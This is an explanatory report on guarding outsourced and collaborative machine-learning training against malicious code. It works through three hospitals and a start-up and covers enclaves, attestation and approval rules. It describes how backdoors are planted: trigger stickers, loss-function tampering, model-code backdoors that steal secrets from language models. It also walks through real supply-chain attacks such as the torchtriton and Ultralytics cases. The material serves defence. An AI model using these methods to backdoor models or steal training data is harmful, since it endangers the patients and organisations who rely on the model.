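# Checking Training Code for Hidden Backdoors in Outsourced and Collaborative Machine Learning

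## Who has to trust whose code when training is shared or outsourced?

A machine learning model is a program that people fit to data instead of writing by hand. The training code does the fitting by reading the data and repeatedly adjusting the model until its answers are close to the right ones. An organisation that trains on its own data and machines, with code its own staff wrote, has fairly little to fear from that code. But many organisations pay a supplier to train a model because they lack the computers or the skill. Others have too little data alone, so they pool it with similar organisations on a server that none of them controls. In both cases, the organisation hands its data to code that someone else wrote or runs, and gets back a model made of millions of numbers that nobody can read like an ordinary program. Malicious training code can give that model a hidden behaviour or use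 it to leak the data.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what cryptographic tools can do for AI, describes several kinds of organisation that want to pool data: hospitals with patient records, banks looking for financial crime, and companies trying to spot intruders on their networks. At present, such organisations mostly use commercial clouds that comply with health-privacy law, along with access controls, encryption and data-use agreements. This works, but everyone has to trust the cloud provider. The best-known alternative is federated learning, in which each organisation trains on its own premises and sends only model updates to a central server. Allen and colleagues point out that this requires a lot of communication, produces a less accurate model than central training, and lets a malicious member insert a backdoor. Each organisation would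 also still have to trust whoever wrote the training code it runs.

### Three hospitals and a start-up

Suppose three hospitals want a model to find tumours in lung scans, but none has enough scans to train one alone. They rent a server from a cloud company, and each plans to upload its scans with the radiologists' diagnoses. They hire a start-up to write the training code. When training ends, each hospital gets a copy of the model, and the start-up keeps one to sell to other clinics.

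The hospitals are the *participants*, who contribute data to a training run that none of them controls alone. The start-up is the *code author* and the cloud company is the *server operator*. Sometimes one organisation fills two of these roles. A company that sells training as a service usually writes the code and runs the machines, and a hospital with a good software team might write the code for the other two.

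The fourth party is the *library suppliers*, who wrote some of the code the start-up uses. They are easy to forget because nobody signed a contract with them. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) notes that industrial training code typically includes open-source projects, which dozens of contributors update frequently, and modules from commercial vendors. The suppliers' code runs on the hospitals' scans with the same privileges as the start-up's own.

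### One training step

Training code goes round a loop, often many thousands of times. PyTorch's *Optimizing Model Parameters*, a tutorial for a widely used open-source library, shows the whole loop in a few lines. It trains a small network on 60,000 pictures of clothing, 64 at a time, so one pass over the data takes 938 steps. With scans in place of clothes, each step goes like this:

1. **Load a batch.** The data loader picks 64 scans with their diagnoses and turns them into arrays of numbers.
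2. **Run the model.** The model definition fixes the layers of arithmetic that turn a scan into a prediction. The numbers inside those layers that training adjusts are the *weights*.
3. **Compute the loss.** The loss function compares the predictions with the diagnoses and returns a single number, which is larger the more wrong the predictions are.
4. **Compute gradients.** A call to `loss.backward()` works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight went up a little.
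5. **Update the weights.** A call to `optimizer.step()` moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A setting called the learning rate determines how far.

The model θ takes a scan x, whose correct diagnosis is y, and predicts a diagnosis θ(x). The loss is ℓ = L(θ(x), y), where L is the rule for comparing the prediction with the correct diagnosis. The gradient is g = ∇ℓ, and the simplest optimiser replaces the weights θ with θ − ηg, where η is the learning rate (0.001 in the tutorial).

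This loop adjusts the weights in whatever way lowers the loss, with no separate check that the model is learning to recognise tumours. Whoever writes the data loader and the loss function therefore decides what the model learns. If the loader swaps a few diagnoses, or the loss function has an extra term, the gradient calculation and the optimiser will still work correctly, but they will train the model towards the wrong thing. The start-up's script also contains only a small part of the code that runs. The call to `backward()` takes up one line, and the code that computes the gradients is in the library.

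### Backdoors

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs containing a feature chosen by the attacker, called the *trigger*. The form of the problem discussed here goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). *BadNets* describes a user who outsources training. The user fixes the model's architecture (the number and type of its layers), and the trainer sends back weights. Because the user does not fully trust the trainer, they set aside some examples and accept the model only if its accuracy on them is above some threshold. The trainer may do anything to produce the weights, including adding or relabelling data, changing the learning rate, or setting the weights by hand. The trainer succeeds if the model passes the user's test but gives wrong answers whenever the trigger is present.

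An attacker can add a backdoor even when the user fixes the network's architecture, because an ordinary network can learn both the intended task and the backdoor. The user would notice the more obvious design, a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first. Gu and colleagues copied training images, added the trigger to the copies, gave them the wrong label, and trained more or less as usual.

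Their main test used a detector for American street signs. The triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The backdoored detectors labelled a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed-limit sign more than 90% of the time. On clean images, the honestly trained detector had an average accuracy of 90.0%, and the backdoored ones had 89.3% (yellow square), 87.1% (bomb) and 90.2% (flower). They also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

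The user's accuracy test does not detect any of this because the test images contain no stickers. A user who does not know the trigger has no reason to include it.

For the hospitals, the equivalent is a model that reports "no tumour" whenever a scan has a small bright mark in one corner. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) mentions a skin-cancer screener that misdiagnoses in this way among the possible consequences. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a clearer motive, in which a bank outsources a model that approves loans. The dishonest supplier then sells customers a "profile-cleaning" service, which tells them which insignificant digits of their application to change so that the model approves the loan. A diagnostic model that determines what an insurer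 pays for would offer much the same opportunity.

The 2017 trainer wrote the code, ran it and saw the result. The hospitals have split those tasks between a start-up and a cloud company, but this helps less than one might hope. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed that an attacker who only supplies code, and never sees the data, the training run or the finished model, can still plant a backdoor. They call this *code poisoning*. Gao and colleagues rate it as the attack that requires the least from the attacker and could reach the most victims.

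### A model that leaks

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates attacks on machine learning by what the attacker is after. A backdoor is an *integrity violation*: the model gives answers that suit the attacker. A *privacy compromise* is a different harm, in which information about the training data gets out. (The institute's remaining category, making the system unavailable or useless, matters less here, because the hospitals would notice a useless model straight away.)

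Cutting off the network stops training code from sending scans out directly, but the trained model still has to leave the server, and its weights can hold a good deal of the data the code processed. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack contained entirely in the code that defines a language model. During training, that code picks out unpredictable strings in the data, such as passwords or access keys, and the attacker can later use a trigger to recover them character by character. In the hospitals' case, the start-up receives a copy of the model under its contract, so it would not need to break into any system to get the weights.

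A backdoor hurts patients whom doctors later diagnose using the model, while a leak hurts patients whose scans were used to train it. Backdoors and leaks also need separate checks, because a model could diagnose every scan correctly, with or without the trigger, and still have patient records stored in its weights.

### What each party controls

NIST also classifies attackers by what they can change. It treats control of the source code as a separate capability, which includes control of third-party libraries and the random number generator. For the hospitals, assuming the server has no special protection, this classification gives the following results.

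| Attacker | Controls | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Code author (the start-up) | Data loading, model definition, loss, optimiser, settings | Does not run the server, but does receive the finished model |
| Server operator (the cloud company) | Machines, operating system, storage, network; can read the scans and swap the code or the weights | Has no say in which code the hospitals agree on |
| Fellow participant (another hospital) | Its own scans and diagnoses, and its say in choosing the code | Cannot see the others' scans directly, but can probe its copy of the model |
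| Library supplier | Code that the training script calls, often in many other projects too | Usually does not know whose data the code will meet |

The server operator's row is the alarming one, and it is also the one that hardware can do most about.

### Hashes, enclaves and attestation

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that give the same string. Three hospitals can therefore check that they all have the same code by comparing one line of text.

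An *enclave*, or trusted execution environment, is an area that the processor protects from the rest of the machine. It may hold a single process or a whole virtual machine. Normally the operator's software runs underneath a customer's program and can see and change everything in it, but Allen and colleagues explain that it can do neither inside an enclave. *Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors*, by Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues, proposed using enclaves for the hospitals' purpose, so that several organisations could analyse their data jointly while keeping each dataset private. Large neural networks need graphics chips as well as ordinary processors, and Nvidia's H100 chips have had a generally available mode for enclave use since June 2024. Allen and colleagues put the slowdown at under 7% for running a finished language model with 8 billion weights, but that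 figure doesn't cover training.

A *measurement* is the hash of the code and settings loaded into an enclave. The hardware computes it, so the operator cannot simply enter the value the hospitals expect. *Sharing without Showing* (2024) describes how each user can read the source code, compile it independently, and use the measurement to check that the result matches what is running on the server.

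The measurement reaches them through *remote attestation*. The processor uses a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer to sign a report containing the measurement. A hospital releases the key that decrypts its scans only after checking the signature and confirming that the measurement matches the one it expected. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (2024) describes a system that releases keys this way, after checking both the service code and the agreed configuration of the training session. The hospital still has to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have broken enclaves.

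### Harmless code and faithful execution

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an informational overview by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues from the Internet Engineering Task Force, gives the example of a healthcare system that sends patient records to a machine only if it knows the machine is in a good state, "for some value of 'good'". Attestation can establish which code the enclave loaded, but not whether that code should have access to a patient's scan. The hospitals have to settle that some other way before they release anything.

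So they face two questions. Is the agreed code harmless? And did the agreed code run?

Suppose the start-up hides a backdoor in the loss function and all three hospitals overlook it. The enclave loads the code, the measurement matches, and the signature is valid, so the hospitals receive strong evidence that the malicious code ran unaltered. Now suppose the start-up is honest and the hospitals read every line, but there is no enclave and the cloud company secretly runs a different version. Even a careful and correct review protects nobody in this case, because the code that ran is not the code the hospitals read. The code author and the library suppliers are the suspects when the code itself may be harmful, while the server operator is the main suspect when a different version may have run.

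Goldwasser and colleagues give a mathematical reason to check how training is run, as well as the algorithm and data. Training usually starts from random numbers. They proved, for two simple kinds of model and under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a supplier can run the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, cheat only in choosing those numbers, and plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find, even with full access to the weights and training data. They consider making the supplier prove that it ran the training correctly, including the choice of random numbers, but they say this deals only with a supplier who provides raw computing power for a standard training algorithm. When the supplier also provides the expertise, they call the problem "considerably harder" and leave it open. The three hospitals face this harder problem because they hired the start-up to write training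 code they could not write themselves, so the start-up is also best able to spot something wrong in it.

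## How do participants review and agree on training code before releasing data?

The hospitals could not write the training code themselves, but they can keep their scans unreadable to it until they have looked at it. Ohrimenko and colleagues proposed a protocol in 2016 that works in this order. With the three hospitals as the data owners, it goes like this:

1. **Review the code.** The start-up sends the training code to all three hospitals. Each one reads it and works out the measurement that an enclave should report after loading it.
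2. **Load it into an enclave.** The cloud company does this on its own server.
3. **Upload encrypted scans.** Each hospital encrypts its scans with a key of its own and uploads them. The cloud company now has files it cannot read.
4. **Check the attestation.** Each hospital asks for a signed report and compares the measurement in it with the one from step 1. The hospital puts a fresh random number in its request, and the report has to contain that number, so the cloud company cannot send an old report.
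5. **Release the keys.** The report also covers a public key that the enclave has just generated. Each hospital uses it to encrypt its own key, which only that enclave can then recover.
6. **Train.** The code decrypts the scans inside the enclave and trains on all of them together.
7. **Receive the model.** The enclave encrypts the finished model for the hospitals and the start-up, and each downloads its copy.

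A hospital can upload its encrypted scans before checking the server because no one can use them without the key. If the hospital isn't satisfied with the report on the server, it keeps its key and has lost only the time the upload took.

Software can handle every step here except reading the code. Ohrimenko and colleagues assumed that the code was benign and that all the parties had inspected it or verified it automatically. This was reasonable because they were working on a different leak. A server operator who cannot read an enclave's memory may still see which parts of memory the program uses, and if that depends on the data, it reveals some of the data. They adapted five learning methods, including neural networks and decision trees, so that the pattern of memory use does not depend on the data. A reviewer who wants this protection also has to check for it, since benign code may well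 lack it.

But the assumption takes for granted most of what the hospitals have to do. They have to decide who reads the code and how carefully (reviewers miss a good deal), and make sure that the program in the enclave was built from the source they read. They also need a rule for what happens if one of them objects, or if the start-up wants to change a line later.

Data owners do sometimes review an outsider's code in this way. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 trial at Dailymotion, a French video platform, in which outside researchers wanted to know whether its recommendation algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. The researchers developed their code on mock data from Dailymotion, then sent it back with an explanation of what it would do. Dailymotion reviewed the code and let it run on the real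 records, which the researchers never saw. The hospitals could likewise provide invented scans for the start-up to debug its code on, so that it has fewer changes to ask for later. But Dailymotion's staff could understand the result the researchers wanted, which was the answer to one question, whereas nobody can read the model that the start-up's code produces.

### From the source to the hash

The processor hashes the program in memory, not the source code that the hospitals read. Software tools turn the source into that program during the *build*, when they compile it, collect the libraries and pack everything into one image. If only the start-up does the build, it can show the hospitals clean source and then build the image from different code. The attestation will still match the measurement the hospitals expect, because the start-up gave them that measurement.

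So each hospital should build the code itself and compare hashes, but even without tampering, two builds of the same source often give different hashes. Build tools may write the date or a folder name into the output, or pack files in whatever order the disk returns them. To make the build *reproducible*, the start-up specifies the exact compiler and fixes the date, folder and file order, so that anyone who repeats the build gets bit-for-bit identical output.

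If the build instructions ask for the latest version of a library, two hospitals that build on different days may get different code. To prevent this, the start-up has to *pin* every library, including those that other libraries call, by listing its exact version and the hash of its file. The hash is needed because a version number alone doesn't guarantee that both hospitals get the same code.

With this in place, the three hospitals build on their own machines and compare the results with each other and with the start-up's. The value they agree on is the one they look for in step 4. If the values differ, somebody may have tampered with a build or somebody may have the wrong compiler, and no hospital should release a key until they have found out which. If the values match, the hospitals have good evidence that the start-up's build added nothing. (It is not perfect evidence. If all three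 downloaded the same tampered compiler, they would all get the same wrong hash.)

Much training code is written in Python, and a Python program is a text file that another program, the interpreter, reads and runs. An enclave's measurement may cover only the interpreter, because the script is loaded later as an ordinary file. A hospital that checked only this measurement would know that a genuine copy of Python was running, but the start-up could still have it run any script.

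Gregor, Ozga and colleagues (2020), in *Trust Management as a Service*, avoid this with PALÆMON, a service that attests enclaves before giving them their keys. PALÆMON identifies a program by its measurement and a hash covering all the files it can open, including the script and libraries. Each program's policy also fixes its command line and environment variables, since a bad setting can make otherwise safe code leak data. The hospitals therefore have to agree on the learning rate, the list of scans to load, and anything else the script reads when it starts, as well as the script itself.

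### Recording who agreed to what

Besides matching hashes, the hospitals need a record of their consent, in a form that the software releasing the keys can act on.

*Perun* (Ozga, Le Quoc and Fetzer, 2021) has each party write its own policy. The parties all attest a shared policy manager, which runs in an enclave, and then send it their policies. The start-up's policy would list the command that starts training, the hash of the code, the encrypted folders that the code may use, and the start-up's public key. Each hospital's policy would allow the start-up's program to receive the key to the hospital's scans. The policy manager generates the keys, so no person sees them, and sends them only to a program with the right hash. It accepts a new version of a policy only if the owner of the old version has signed it.

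This protects each party's policy from everyone else, but it may not protect the hospitals from the start-up. In Ozga and colleagues' example, the code owner's policy contains the hash of the code, and the code owner can change that policy with its own signature. A hospital that gave access to "the start-up's training program" without requiring a particular hash could release its scans to code it had never read.

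PALÆMON, which supplies much of the design of Perun's policy manager, addresses this problem by letting a policy name a board. It requests approval from the board members before it lets anyone create, read, change or delete the policy, and some members can have a veto. Gregor and colleagues suggest that a data provider might supply data only to programs whose board gives it a veto. For the hospitals, this veto seems essential to making the arrangement safe.

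In Azure Confidential Clean Rooms, a cloud service, participants vote on a joint contract instead of setting separate policies. Microsoft's *Azure Clean Room Samples* demonstrates the procedure with invented companies. The members form a consortium, which keeps its proposals and votes on a tamper-resistant ledger. Each member writes a fragment of the contract. For example, a hospital would list its datasets, and the start-up would list its program with its command and settings. The operator merges the fragments and proposes the result, which the members download, check and vote on.

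They then vote again, on the template for deploying the clean room and the policy that identifies it once it is running. This step turns the readable contract into something hardware can check. Each hospital encrypts its data keys only after this vote. It uses another key, made for this contract, and stores that key under a rule that releases it only to the agreed clean room.

A careful member can recompute the policy from scratch, which takes 10 to 15 minutes. The samples instead use precomputed fragments, and their scripts accept the deployment proposals "without any verification". That's fine for a demonstration, but a hospital that copied the scripts would have a record of agreeing to proposals that nobody had reviewed.

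According to Microsoft's *Azure Confidential Clean Rooms*, the main version of the service runs database queries, and customers who want to train models have to apply separately. In June 2026 the service was still in limited preview and not meant for production or personal data, so hospitals could try the procedure but not yet with patients' scans.

The members can also vote to change what they agreed. In *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026) argue that rules that can be changed by a vote give no definite guarantee about what will happen to the data later. They instead propose a *Commitment Manifest*, a file that lists the participants, the pieces of code each one supplies, how those pieces connect, which data each may read, and who gets each output.

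One participant sends the manifest to the attestation agent, a small program inside the virtual machine. The agent locks the manifest and rejects any replacement, so changing it requires resetting the whole machine. The other participants request an attestation report and a signed copy of the manifest, and they send their scans or code only if both are as they expected.

The lock makes the manifest permanent, but the hospitals still have to choose the right contents for it. When the start-up submits its code, the prototype's agent checks whether the code requests access the manifest doesn't allow, but doesn't compare the code with the hash of a version the hospitals reviewed. So the start-up could apparently show the hospitals one program and submit another that requests the same access. To prevent this, the hospitals would want to add the reviewed version's hash to the manifest and have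 the agent check the submitted code against it.

### A bug on day nine

Suppose training takes two weeks, and on the ninth day the start-up finds that the data loader has been reading one hospital's scans at the wrong brightness. The fix is only two lines long, but what happens next depends on how the hospitals recorded their consent.

| Arrangement | Who has to approve the fix | What happens to the nine days' work |
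|---|---|---|
| Perun, as in the printed example | The start-up alone, by signing a new version of its policy | The new code can open the old encrypted files and carry on from any saved progress |
| PALÆMON with a policy board | As many board members as the policy requires, with no veto | As with Perun |
| Azure Confidential Clean Rooms | The consortium, under whatever voting rule it chose | The operator deploys the new version, which can carry on if the old one saved its progress |
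| Two-Way Confidential VM | Every participant, by agreeing to a new manifest and sending its data again | The machine's memory goes, and training starts again |

The start-up will want a policy that the hospitals can amend. Its fix is genuine, and without it they either lose nine days or end up with a worse model. Gregor and colleagues also favor allowing updates because researchers will keep finding attacks on enclaves. They want operators to be able to patch the software and disable vulnerable versions quickly.

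But the hospitals may review the fix less carefully on day nine, when the scans are already on the server, everybody wants the model, and two lines look harmless. A dishonest start-up could exploit this by writing a first version with a real bug but no backdoor, then putting the backdoor in the fix. A manifest that nobody can amend makes this harder, because the fix has to go through the same procedure as the original code. The hospitals could still approve the new manifest without careful review, but a hospital that does nothing contributes no scans under it. If a majority can amend the policy instead, a hospital that does nothing may have its scans processed by code it hasn't read.

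The timings in *Perun* give some idea of how long it would take to restart training. The graphics chips of 2021 had no enclave mode, so Ozga and colleagues let data leave the enclave for the graphics chip under a locked-down operating system, whose hash they also put in the policy. One pass over 6.1 gigabytes of brain tumour scans then took 9 minutes and 55 seconds, so the hospitals could repeat a hundred passes in under 17 hours. With everything inside the enclave and no graphics chip, a single pass took more than 257 hours. A hundred passes would take almost three years, and the hospitals would be very unlikely to agree to a restart that long just to change a brightness setting.

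The fixed manifest therefore looks like the better choice for a model of the size that three hospitals are likely to train. The case for amendments gets stronger as runs get longer. The hospitals could also split a long run into several short ones, each with a new manifest, and pass the half-trained model from one to the next. They would then have to make sure that nobody could read or change the model while it was stored between runs. A practical objection to the fixed manifest is that Thijsman and colleagues did not test their prototype on training. They tested it on arithmetic, a database and a finished model that recognises handwritten digits, all on an ordinary processor.

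Some changes are safe to make without a vote. In PALÆMON, the supplier of a Python image can publish a list of approved versions, and a program will run only with a version that is on both the supplier's list and its own. If the supplier discovers a security hole and removes a version from its list, every program that imports the list can no longer run with that version. The supplier can withdraw approved code but cannot add code that the hospitals haven't approved.

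Other changes may not look like code changes. In Microsoft's samples, the consortium can approve extra documents after the clean room has started, and the program looks them up as it runs. If the start-up put its training settings in such a document, it could ask the hospitals on day nine to approve new settings that change how training works, without altering the program or its hash. The hospitals should review the new settings as they would a code change.

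### Who has to say yes

The original protocol needs no voting rule at the start, because each hospital holds its own key and can refuse to release it. Once the policy manager or the enclave has the keys, each hospital depends on the rule for changing the group's agreement.

Gregor and colleagues show how to set the number of approvals a change needs. If at most *f* of the *n* members are unreliable at any one time, through malice or neglect, then requiring *f* + 1 approvals ensures that at least one comes from a member who reviewed the change properly and thought it was safe.

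The three hospitals and the start-up make four members. If only the start-up might be unreliable, then *f* = 1 and two approvals are enough. A member who approves code without really reading it also counts as unreliable, so if two of the hospitals might do this, *f* rises to 3 and the change needs all four approvals. Gregor and colleagues describe unanimity as the usual convention in practice. A weaker rule would be hard to defend for medical records when nobody knows in advance which hospital will read the code.

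Requiring a majority is weaker than requiring unanimous approval. Microsoft's *Governance*, part of the documentation for the software behind the clean rooms' ledger, uses a group of four equal members as its example. A strict majority of that group is three votes, so the start-up and two inattentive hospitals could outvote the hospital that found the backdoor.

The documentation also has a sample rule from Microsoft under which a majority can accept a proposal but any single member can veto it. This protects members slightly less than unanimity does, because a proposal can pass before everyone has voted. The software counts the votes each time one comes in, and it accepts the proposal as soon as a majority has voted for it and nobody has voted against it. If the start-up and two hospitals vote yes on Monday, the proposal passes that day, and the third hospital, which planned to finish reading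 on Wednesday, loses its chance to veto. The hospitals should choose a rule that counts a missing vote as a no.

For database queries, Microsoft requires approval from every collaborator whose dataset the query uses. This rule suits the hospitals' problem well because it lets each hospital veto the use of its own data. The cloud company could join the consortium and vote, but its vote couldn't replace that of a hospital whose patients are at risk.

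If every hospital must approve the code, one hospital can delay an urgent fix because its only reviewer is on holiday, or threaten to delay it to get better terms. But if the hospitals cannot agree, they can stop the run and lose some computing time and perhaps some goodwill. If a majority instead overrules a hospital that was right to object, that hospital's patients may permanently lose their privacy.

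### When a hospital has nobody to read the code

Unanimous approval is only useful if the members know what they are approving. If one of the hospitals has an IT department but nobody who knows machine learning, its staff can still repeat the build and compare hashes. They can also check that each library is pinned, that the program has no network access, and that the list of people who receive the model matches the one in the contract.

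Participants such as hospitals probably cannot judge the training code themselves. An extra term in the loss function might be a standard way to keep the model's weights small, or it might be a backdoor, and telling the two apart takes someone who has written loss functions. Each hospital could hire a specialist, but three hospitals might then pay three specialists to read the same code, and pay them again for every fix.

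Participants could share an auditor instead. Gregor and colleagues allow a member of the policy board to be either an organisation that checks software for its clients and approves particular measurements, or an automatic service that analyses the source code. An auditor may also get to see more, since a start-up that won't show its code to three hospitals might show it to one firm under a non-disclosure agreement.

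When three hospitals all follow the same auditor, their approvals amount to one opinion. In the formula above, a mistake by the auditor makes all three hospitals unreliable at once. Their approvals may look like independent checks, but the record would show the same three approvals even if two of the hospitals had never opened the file.

It is better to give the auditor a seat on the board alongside the hospitals, so that a change needs both its approval and theirs. The hospitals should choose and pay the auditor themselves, because an auditor that depends on the start-up for its next job has a reason to rush. The auditor should sign the hash of what it reviewed, and the hospitals' IT departments should check that their own builds give the same hash. If one hospital has a machine learning team, that team should still read the code, because two reviewers who work separately won't always miss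 the same thing.

### Rival states

Governments that don't trust each other face a similar problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) considers how states could check that their rivals are keeping to an agreement about advanced AI. One state might need to test another's model, for example to find out whether it would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. The model's owner doesn't want to hand it over, and the state testing it doesn't want to reveal its questions, since the owner could then prepare for them.

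Their proposal for this is similar to the hospitals' protocol. Each side encrypts what it wants to protect and gives access only to one particular program running on particular hardware. Both sides can inspect the program's code beforehand, and a digital signature later confirms that the results came from that program. The state with the model takes the hospitals' role, and the state that writes the test takes the start-up's.

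The UK's AI Safety Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have tried this on a small scale. According to Beers and Toner, the institute supplied biology questions and the code to run them on a model. Anthropic could read the code but not the questions. An enclave held the model and the questions, and produced certificates that it had run only code both sides had approved. The evaluation took less than two hours. The approval procedure was real, but the stakes were low because the model was GPT-2 and the questions were public.

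Rival states would have more reason, and more money, to attack the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers the technical side of such tests nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, but warns that existing hardware may not be secure enough. Baker and colleagues also expect current versions to be hackable, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this type.

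A state can reasonably insist that the test program output only "pass" or "fail", which leaves very little room to smuggle out a model's weights even if the state's reviewers missed something in the code. The hospitals can't limit the output this way because they want the start-up's program to output a model, which contains millions of numbers.

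## How does malicious code get into a training pipeline, and has it happened?

Even if the hospitals read every line the start-up wrote, they can still run code from people they don't know. The start-up's script calls libraries, may begin from a model that someone else published, and passes through build systems and employees' accounts on its way to the server. Attackers have already used several of these routes against real machine learning software.

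### A counterfeit library

For five days in December 2022, people who used pip, Python's standard installer, to install the nightly version of PyTorch (a daily test build) on Linux also got malware. The stable version was safe. According to PyTorch, the nightly version needed a package called torchtriton, which its developers kept in their own package store. Somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public store that pip uses by default. When pip found the name in both places, it took the package from PyPI, so the attacker didn't have to break into PyTorch's systems.

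The counterfeit contained a program that collected the machine's name, the username and the environment variables, where programmers often keep access keys. It also read the user's keys for logging in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, skipping any larger than about 100 kilobytes. It sent all this out in DNS queries, the requests that computers make to look up internet addresses, which many networks let through. The program ran only when other code loaded the triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default, so some people who installed the counterfeit will not have had their data taken.

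PyTorch's developers learned of the problem on 30 December. They renamed their own package and registered a dummy package on PyPI so that nobody could repeat the trick. The uploader claimed to have had no malicious intent and to have been looking for vulnerable companies. TechRadar's *PyTorch hit by severe security compromise* reports that some experts doubted this because an ethical hacker would have left the login keys alone and because the program used known techniques for avoiding analysis.

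Pinning would have helped the hospitals only if they had done it early enough. Pip would have rejected the counterfeit if they had recorded the hash of the genuine package in November. But if they had waited until 27 December, all three might have recorded the counterfeit's hash instead, and their builds would still have matched.

An enclave with no network access would have prevented the scans from leaking. But the hospitals' staff also install the libraries on their own machines to build and test the code, and those machines are usually on the network. A malicious library could steal a hospital's passwords from them before the hospital had released any scans.

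### Clean source, poisoned build

Ultralytics is a popular Python package for finding objects in images, so a start-up building a tumour detector might well use it. In December 2024, an attacker got malicious code into four published versions of the package.

Like many open-source projects, Ultralytics used GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's scripts automatically. One script handled changes that outsiders proposed, and another built the package and published it on PyPI. *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026) describes how the attacker got from the first script to the second:

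1. **Propose a change.** The attacker made a copy of the project, hid a command in the name of a branch (a line of development within the copy), and proposed a change from it.
2. **Run the command.** The script that handled proposals pasted the branch name into a command line, so the project's own build system ran the attacker's command.
3. **Poison the cache.** That script could write to a cache, a store of files that later builds reuse to save time. The attacker put malicious files there.
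4. **Wait for a release.** The publishing script restored the cache, packed the malicious files into the new version and uploaded it.

The attacker only had to propose the change, without anyone accepting it. The developers had fixed the flaw with branch names in August 2024 but accidentally reintroduced it ten days after the public warning about it.

The malicious files installed a cryptocurrency miner on the victim's machine. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) states that the bad versions were available for over 12 hours. Users noticed before long, partly because the miner used so much processing power. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) mentions one report that the published code differed from the code on GitHub, and another from a user whose processor kept jumping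 to 100%.

A hospital that read the Ultralytics source code on GitHub would have found nothing wrong. The hospitals could have built the start-up's program three times and got three identical hashes, since each would have downloaded the same ready-made Ultralytics file containing the miner. Reproducible builds of the program don't check whether a library's published file matches its source code. To check that, the hospitals would have to build the library from source as well, and a training program may depend on dozens of libraries.

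PyPI keeps signed records of where some packages were built. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), these records helped investigators by showing that the first two bad versions came from the project's own publishing script, so the fault had to be in the source or the build. The other two had no such record because the attacker had uploaded them directly, using an access token that the project no longer needed but had not cancelled. A user who required a signed record would therefore have rejected the second pair but accepted the first, whose record was accurate because the project's build system had made them.

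### Outside contributors

A more patient attacker could try to get a malicious change accepted. In *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models*, Chen and Pattabiraman (2025) consider an attacker who poses as an ordinary developer of a shared training codebase. They expect this attacker to target the loss function or the model's structure. Researchers often customise both for good reasons, so an unusual change to either doesn't stand out.

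Many users don't look at the code anyway. Chen and Pattabiraman cite an earlier survey in which, on average, more than 64% of participants admitted to using outside code without inspecting it. People commonly check whether the resulting model performs well on their own task, but the backdoored street-sign detectors passed that test.

### Code that arrives with the weights

Instead of training a model from scratch, the start-up could download a published one and continue training it on the hospitals' scans, which usually takes less data. For a standard design, the download needs only the weights and a settings file, because a common library already contains the code for the layers. If a new design uses operations that the library lacks, the publisher includes Python files that define them.

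In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) studied how common it is for a library to run code supplied by a model's publisher. When the user sets an option such as `trust_remote_code=True`, the library downloads the publisher's Python files and runs them with all the user's privileges. Many users misunderstand the option, and some think it only lets the library read a description of the model.

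| Platform | Repositories that include their own code | Share of the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 of about 2.1 million | 1.7% |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 of about 193,000 | 3.2% |
| ModelScope | 3,193 of about 69,000 | 4.6% |
| PyTorch Hub | all 26 | 100% |
| OpenMMLab | all 16 | 100% |

These add up to 46,097 repositories, which Siddiq and colleagues round to about 45,000. The number of different programs is probably lower, because OpenCSG's count jumped in 2024 when the platform began copying repositories from elsewhere. In addition, the code runs automatically only after the user has set the option.

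Fewer than one in fifty models on Hugging Face, the largest of the five platforms, comes with its own code, but the practice is common among the leading models. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* includes a survey of the 60 leading text-generation models there, nearly half of which require users to let the publisher's code run. Leading models are more likely to have a new design, and thousands of derivative models then inherit the code. A start-up that wants a recent language model may find it hard to avoid running such code.

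The five platforms offer limited protection. Hugging Face scans every upload, mostly for known kinds of malware. OpenMMLab's maintainers review contributions by hand. Siddiq and colleagues found no documented automatic scanning at the other three, and none of the five confines the code to a full sandbox when it runs.

Siddiq and colleagues ran 7,657 malware-detection rules over the repositories and found no clear evidence that the custom code was malicious. About 7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code set off at least one rule, but more than four-fifths of the matches were for a rule that recognises a 3D graphics format. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary malware, such as programs that steal passwords. It is weak evidence about backdoors or leaks, because the rules match only known malicious patterns, and a few extra lines of arithmetic in a model definition would not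 trigger them. The laboratory attack in *Secret Stealing Attacks* hides its code in this kind of file.

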